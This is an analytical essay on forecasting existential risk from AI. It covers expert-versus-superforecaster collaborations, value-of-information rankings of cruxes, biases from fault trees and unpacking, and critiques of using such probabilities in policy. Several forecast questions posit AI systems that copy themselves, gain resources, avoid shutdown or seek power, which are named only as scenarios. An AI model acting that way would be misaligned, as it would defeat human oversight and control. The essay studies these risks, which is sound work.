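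The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A bloodless takeover that left most people alive and productive did not count.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so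 simple misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them, nearly all about events before 2030. The table shows five of the most informative. Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with one another.

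| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance it happens | Risk from AI if it does | Risk if it does not | Sceptics: chance it happens | Risk from AI if it does | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
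| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% to extinction from AI | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% confident that a technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median sceptic would not change their own. Some popular topics of debate made no difference to the median person's estimate in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

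### Measuring what an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by their *value of information*, which measures how much uncertainty we should expect an answer to remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p, which reproduces their published example, is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The entropy H of a probability p is zero if p is 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. In one example, someone gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. Learning that this will happen would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and learning that it won't would lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0.722 now and would average about 0.707 once they know the answer. Learning the answer would therefore remove only about 2% of their uncertainty on average,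 although it would move their estimate by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

The measure accounts for how likely each answer is, so a dramatic event can rank low if it is unlikely. Sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters with rising death tolls by 2030, but they gave this only about a 0.25% chance. When the researchers picked the best question for each participant, that question typically removed about 5% of the uncertainty for the worried group and 10% for the sceptics.

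No question could remove much of the disagreement between the groups either. The best candidate was the one about evaluators. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through it for a typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a worried participant with the alias Yael:

| | Chance that evaluators find the abilities | Risk now | Risk if they do | Risk if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
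| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| **Gap in percentage points** | | **22.7** | **30.3** | **19.2** |

The gap would widen if evaluators found the abilities and narrow if they did not. The geometric mean of the pair's odds implies a 22% chance that they will find them, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap.

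The expected gap shrinks only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is. If they agreed on that, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because each person's expected future credence has to equal their present credence. Answering the question can therefore resolve only their disagreement about what evaluators will find by 2030, while most of the gap concerns what would happen afterwards.

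We can't add up the small reductions from several questions either, because the answers are probably correlated. The Forecasting Research Institute notes this in its project summary and says it did not ask participants how the answers were related. For example, if evaluators found that AI could avoid shutdown, AI systems would probably also be better at writing and deploying other AI systems.

### Closer agreement about the next thousand years

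The two groups were much closer on some other questions, such as whether AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The median probability was 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. In Carlsmith's terms, the two groups roughly agreed about feasibility and disagreed about the later steps.

They also disagreed less about other bad outcomes:

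| Outcome | Worried group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human well-being very low within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Part of the original disagreement was about whether a disaster would leave any survivors, since many sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The last question changed both the outcome and the period, so we can't separate their effects. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics may share many of the worried group's fears but expect the danger to come long after 2100.

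### Choosing better questions

McCaslin and colleagues used the value of information to choose which questions forecasters should work on. In hour-long interviews, each expert estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They then described signs of growing danger they might see by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and how much each sign would change their estimate. These answers form a *conditional tree*, which links each event to the factor by which it makes the final outcome more or less likely.

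The researchers turned the signs into precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own forecasts. The table shows the five questions that would remove the most uncertainty on average, and the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause deaths on a large scale by 2050, followed by an ineffective response? | 6.3% |
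| Will AI systems take away basic rights or access to services from many people in a country by 2030? | 3.6% |
| How much revenue will deep learning bring in by 2030? | 1.7% |
| Will developers have to try to disable an expensive AI system that seeks power by 2050? | 1.6% |
| Will pathogens that could cause extinction be feasible by 2030? | 1.4% |
| *Best popular question:* will research on aligning superhuman AI succeed? | 0.3% |

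Among the questions due to resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But the sample was only eight people, and they were fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts put more weight on questions about alignment, so a different panel might have produced a different ranking. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues put the question about extinction and four of the most informative signs on Metaculus, where anyone can give ordinary and conditional forecasts.

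### Forecasts that have resolved

Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration, and many of the most informative ones from the interviews, won't resolve until 2030. But 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which led to the collaboration, have resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

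The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found, however, that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both were too optimistic about climate technology. People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't yet use short-term records to decide between high and low estimates of existential risk.

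The surprises about AI are mainly a reason to raise estimates of feasibility. Differences over feasibility account for only about a fifth of the variation among Carlsmith and his reviewers, excluding Thorstad, so most of their disagreement would remain even if they all agreed on that step.

### Structures nobody has written down

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting your own probabilities into somebody else's breakdown of a question. This can show whether two people disagree about the structure or only about the numbers. For example, Carlsmith's three-step version has nearly the same structure as the one Soares used, with steps for feasibility, alignment and catastrophe. Carlsmith got 4.6% and Soares got 77%, so the number of steps explains very little of their disagreement. Soares's probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for feasibility, 2.7 times for alignment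 and 4.8 times for catastrophe.

We can only borrow a structure that somebody has written down, and the other tests have the same limit. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% covers different credences for his six steps but leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI or in which rapid social change goes badly without any system seeking power. Setting the feasibility slider to zero makes the chain's total zero, even though people could still do great harm with less capable systems. A forecaster can add a catch-all route, as Ord did, but varying the other inputs will not show how probable that route should be.

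## Whether breaking a question into parts improves the answer

A forecaster who adds a catch-all route has to judge the probability of routes they have not listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault Trees* (1978) that people do this badly even when the question is why a car won't start.

### Missing branches

The three psychologists showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

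| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *What "all other" should have been* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

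The last row adds the probability of the removed branches to the original 7.8%. On the first pruned tree, "all other" should have grown sixfold, but it less than doubled. People gave most of the missing probability to the other branches still shown.

Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the first pruned tree gave "all other" 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and his co-authors call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the probability they should have moved to "all other", compared with 16% for the students, though only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

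Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people might fail to think of the missing causes, find the categories ambiguous, or trust the tree they were given. The main problem was failing to think of the missing causes. If so, telling forecasters that their list is incomplete will help less than making them search for what is missing.

These shares had to sum to 100%, so the first experiment shows only that people divided the failures wrongly. But in a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. A forecaster with a short list of routes to catastrophe could therefore underestimate the total risk.

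Carlsmith's chain resembles a heavily pruned tree, with one detailed branch, worth about 5%, and an allowance of one or two percentage points for everything else that involves power-seeking AI. The three groups who saw pruned trees should have made "all other" 2 to 3.3 times as large as they did. If Carlsmith's allowance is too small by the same factor, it should be 2 to 7 points, and his total should be 7% to 12%. This is only an illustration, because nobody can check his allowance against a full tree.

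### Described possibilities seem more likely

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation for such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If s(A) is the support for a description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, the judged probability of A rather than B is

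s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Describing a possibility in more detail, or "unpacking" it, usually increases its support (how strong the evidence for it seems) and so its judged probability. Unpacking the alternative lowers that probability. Suppose a question has four possible answers. Each has a support of 1 when named, but the other three have a combined support of only 2 when lumped together as "something else". Judged separately against "something else", each answer gets a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, so the four probabilities sum to 133%.

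Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found an even larger excess among 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. The physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. On average, they gave a 14% chance that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live for one to ten years, and 69% that he would live longer. These averages sum to 164%, although the outcomes are mutually exclusive.

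The excess in the physicians' estimates appears when a question names only one of several alternatives, not whenever people are asked for a probability. When 149 medical students read the same case, half judged the chance that the patient would survive his stay in hospital and half the chance that he would die there. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%.

Unpacking can also change people's decisions. Another 148 students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one possible diagnosis, 20% would have ordered a brain scan. When it gave the same symptoms but also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% would have ordered one.

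Adding detail doesn't always make an event seem more likely. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues) found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect on its judged probability, while listing unusual ones lowered it. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reported six studies in which adding detail also lowered judged probabilities, especially when people could already think of the details easily. Redden and Frederick think the added complexity makes an event harder to picture. A forecaster who adds unusual scenarios to a list of AI risks might therefore make AI catastrophe seem less likely.

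Even so, adding up the probabilities of routes judged one at a time will probably give too high a total for those routes. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, report that when people judge mutually exclusive events separately, the probabilities generally add up to more than the probability they give to any one of the events happening. The excess grows when the same evidence fits several possibilities. Rapid AI progress is such evidence, because it seems to support stories about misuse, accidents and takeover.

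Listing routes can thus lead people to assign too much probability to the named routes and too little to the unnamed ones. These errors push the total in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger. According to Beard and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that unpacking might have biased their 2008 survey of conference participants. But in both that survey and the 2022 tournament, the medians for separate causes summed to less than the median total, which is weak evidence against the bias.

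Support theory doesn't predict whether the estimate for a chain of steps will be too high or too low. Each step is a yes-or-no question, and the probabilities people give to yes and no tend to sum to 100%. But a step will look less likely if the forecaster describes five ways governments might respond to a dangerous system, and more likely if they describe five ways the system might escape. If small biases of this kind make each of six probabilities a tenth too low, their product will be 47% too low. That would look like the multiple-stage fallacy even if each probability were properly conditional on the earlier steps.

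### When splitting a number helps

Researchers who study estimates of quantities view splitting more favourably. To estimate how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, we could guess the number of households, the share with a Polaroid camera and the number of packs each of those households used in a year, then multiply. According to *Judgmental Decomposition*, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues tested splitting on problems like this in 1975 and concluded that it typically improves accuracy and is unlikely to reduce it.

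MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting a question helped on nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, such as very large numbers, but not on six others. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems, and splitting again improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain quantities. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a review that favours the method, reports an average error reduction of 35% across nine comparisons.

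Splitting a question doesn't always help, because the errors in the parts combine. Suppose we estimate a quantity by multiplying three guesses, each typically too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. Splitting is then better than a direct guess that would have been wrong by a factor of ten, but worse than one that would have been wrong by a factor of two.

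The errors may also be correlated. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. If six estimates are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of about 5.5 when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 64 when the estimates are all too high or all too low.

Splitting the probability of an existential catastrophe into parts may not improve the estimate, even though the probability is uncertain. An American who has no idea how much Polaroid film the country uses still knows roughly how many households it has, but in a chain of events leading to an AI takeover, the probability that people will contain a power-seeking system is about as hard to judge as the probability of the takeover itself. A forecaster's general optimism or pessimism can also affect every step. Nobody can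 check which ways of splitting the question work for extinction, as an experimenter can for Polaroid film by looking up its sales.

Splitting a question is therefore most likely to help when it isolates a part that people know something about, such as laboratory infections. If people know equally little about every part, splitting can still expose disagreements, but these experiments give little reason to expect a more accurate total.

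### Rating the alternatives

Beard and colleagues compared the methods behind the 67 figures they reviewed, along with some that nobody had yet applied to existential hazards. They rated each method's *rigour*, meaning how well it uses the limited evidence, and how well it handles uncertainty. They also asked how practical it was for a small research group:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Practicality |
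|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High |
| Simple models and extrapolation from data | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Medium |
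| Averages weighted by skill or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium |

The analytical arguments include the "doomsday argument", which estimates how long humanity will last by assuming that we live at a typical point in its history. Different versions imply probabilities ranging from less than a 2.5% chance of humanity dying out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century.

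Fault trees and Bayesian networks both break a catastrophe into parts. A *Bayesian network* also gives the probability of each event for every combination of its causes, so it can represent a shared cause that weakens several safeguards at once. This takes many more inputs, since an event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination. When evidence is scarce, the result depends heavily on the numbers the modeller starts with. When the review first appeared in 2020, nobody had used such a network to study existential risk directly.

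The ratings are informal judgements and don't measure accuracy. Beard and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose, but thought researchers should use structured discussion more. In the *Delphi technique*, for example, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to improve people's judgements without also biasing them. David Manheim asked infectious disease experts how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. Many said this was impossible. He challenged them to explain why and asked them to imagine what properties such a disease would need. All but one then accepted that it was possible, and their answers agreed reasonably well. The conversation may have corrected a failure of imagination, but support theory predicts that describing the disease in detail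 would raise the estimates even if they had already been right.

### The case against using the totals in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these totals because the methods behind them are so weak, though they don't object to academics or companies using such forecasts. They start from the principle that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to those it burdens, such as companies that rely on openly released AI models. They think a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

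A forecaster could use *induction*, estimating a probability by counting similar past cases. Insurers do this with car accidents, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Splitting the question into steps weakens their objection slightly, because some steps do have precedents. But alignment and disempowerment, the steps that most divided Carlsmith's reviewers, have no close precedents.

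*Deduction* from a reliable theory works for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There seems to be no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers estimate the computation that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even if their figure were correct, we would not know whether people could control the AI.

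The remaining method is subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the probabilities it produces "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The experts' written reasons rarely included quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed.

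Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if a forecaster has a good record on other questions, we can't tell from it whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it exactly, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better with a logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

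These numbers are so large because the two people are compared on different sets of events. If both forecast the same events, chance affects their scores in nearly the same way, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough with the logarithmic score. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A cruder test is to check whether any of the forecast events happen. Giving each of 300 independent events a 1% chance implies a 95% chance that at least one will happen, so if none does, we have good reason to think the forecaster exaggerates. Overestimation can therefore be detected in principle, and the calculation overstates the difficulty. But its conclusion still holds, because we might learn nothing about someone's skill at forecasting AI from their record on 300 floods and bank failures.

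Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. That is plausible, but forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress, which would bias their estimates of AI risk downwards.

Their other argument for inflation is less convincing. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% when the truth is one in a million loses very little. They conclude that an uncertain forecaster will report the higher end of their range. A footnote explains more precisely that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, though the median might be closer to what we think of as the forecaster's belief. But the mean is the right number for a decision,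 for the same reason that an insurer of untested rockets should charge for the average risk.

### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that policymakers will misread the numbers or take them too literally. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. If officials did a full cost-benefit calculation, even a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject such restrictions, which they expect to increase the risk, and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

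Forecasters can reply that a decision made without an explicit probability still implies one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as a restriction, and the restriction would halve the risk. The restriction is worth having if 0.5 × 1,000 × risk is greater than 1, so if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the restriction would work less well. The essay's claim that restrictions would increase risk is also a judgement about probabilities, and one reader asked how anyone could be confident of it if forecasts are so unreliable. The same reader thought policies should be good choices whether the risk is high or negligible.

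This reply is right about costs and benefits, but it doesn't address the principle about legitimacy. A court can acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, because punishment requires more than probable guilt. A government could likewise refuse to treat a subjective probability as grounds for restricting people, even if it expects the restriction to do more good than harm. Whether it should refuse is a political question about who bears the burden of proof, and people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about it.

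The disagreement also matters less for some policies than for others. In the example, the restriction is worth its cost anywhere in the experts' range of 0.25% to 12%. If it cost 20 instead of 1, the threshold would be 4%, and the decision would depend on which expert we believed. Policymakers can learn this from the range without trusting any single number. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are in that judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their evidence and methods, and they praise the tournament for doing so.

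Another reader pointed out a problem that better evidence would not solve, which is that forecasts of AI risk include some guess about how hard people will try to prevent a catastrophe. Similarly, if astronomers were certain that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk of an impact near zero, but we would still need to do the deflecting. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, so a forecaster should estimate the total risk with and without the policy. Suppose the estimates are 4% with the policy and 6% without it. If both are three times too high, the policy still removes a third of the risk, but it lowers the risk by only about 0.67 percentage points instead of 2.
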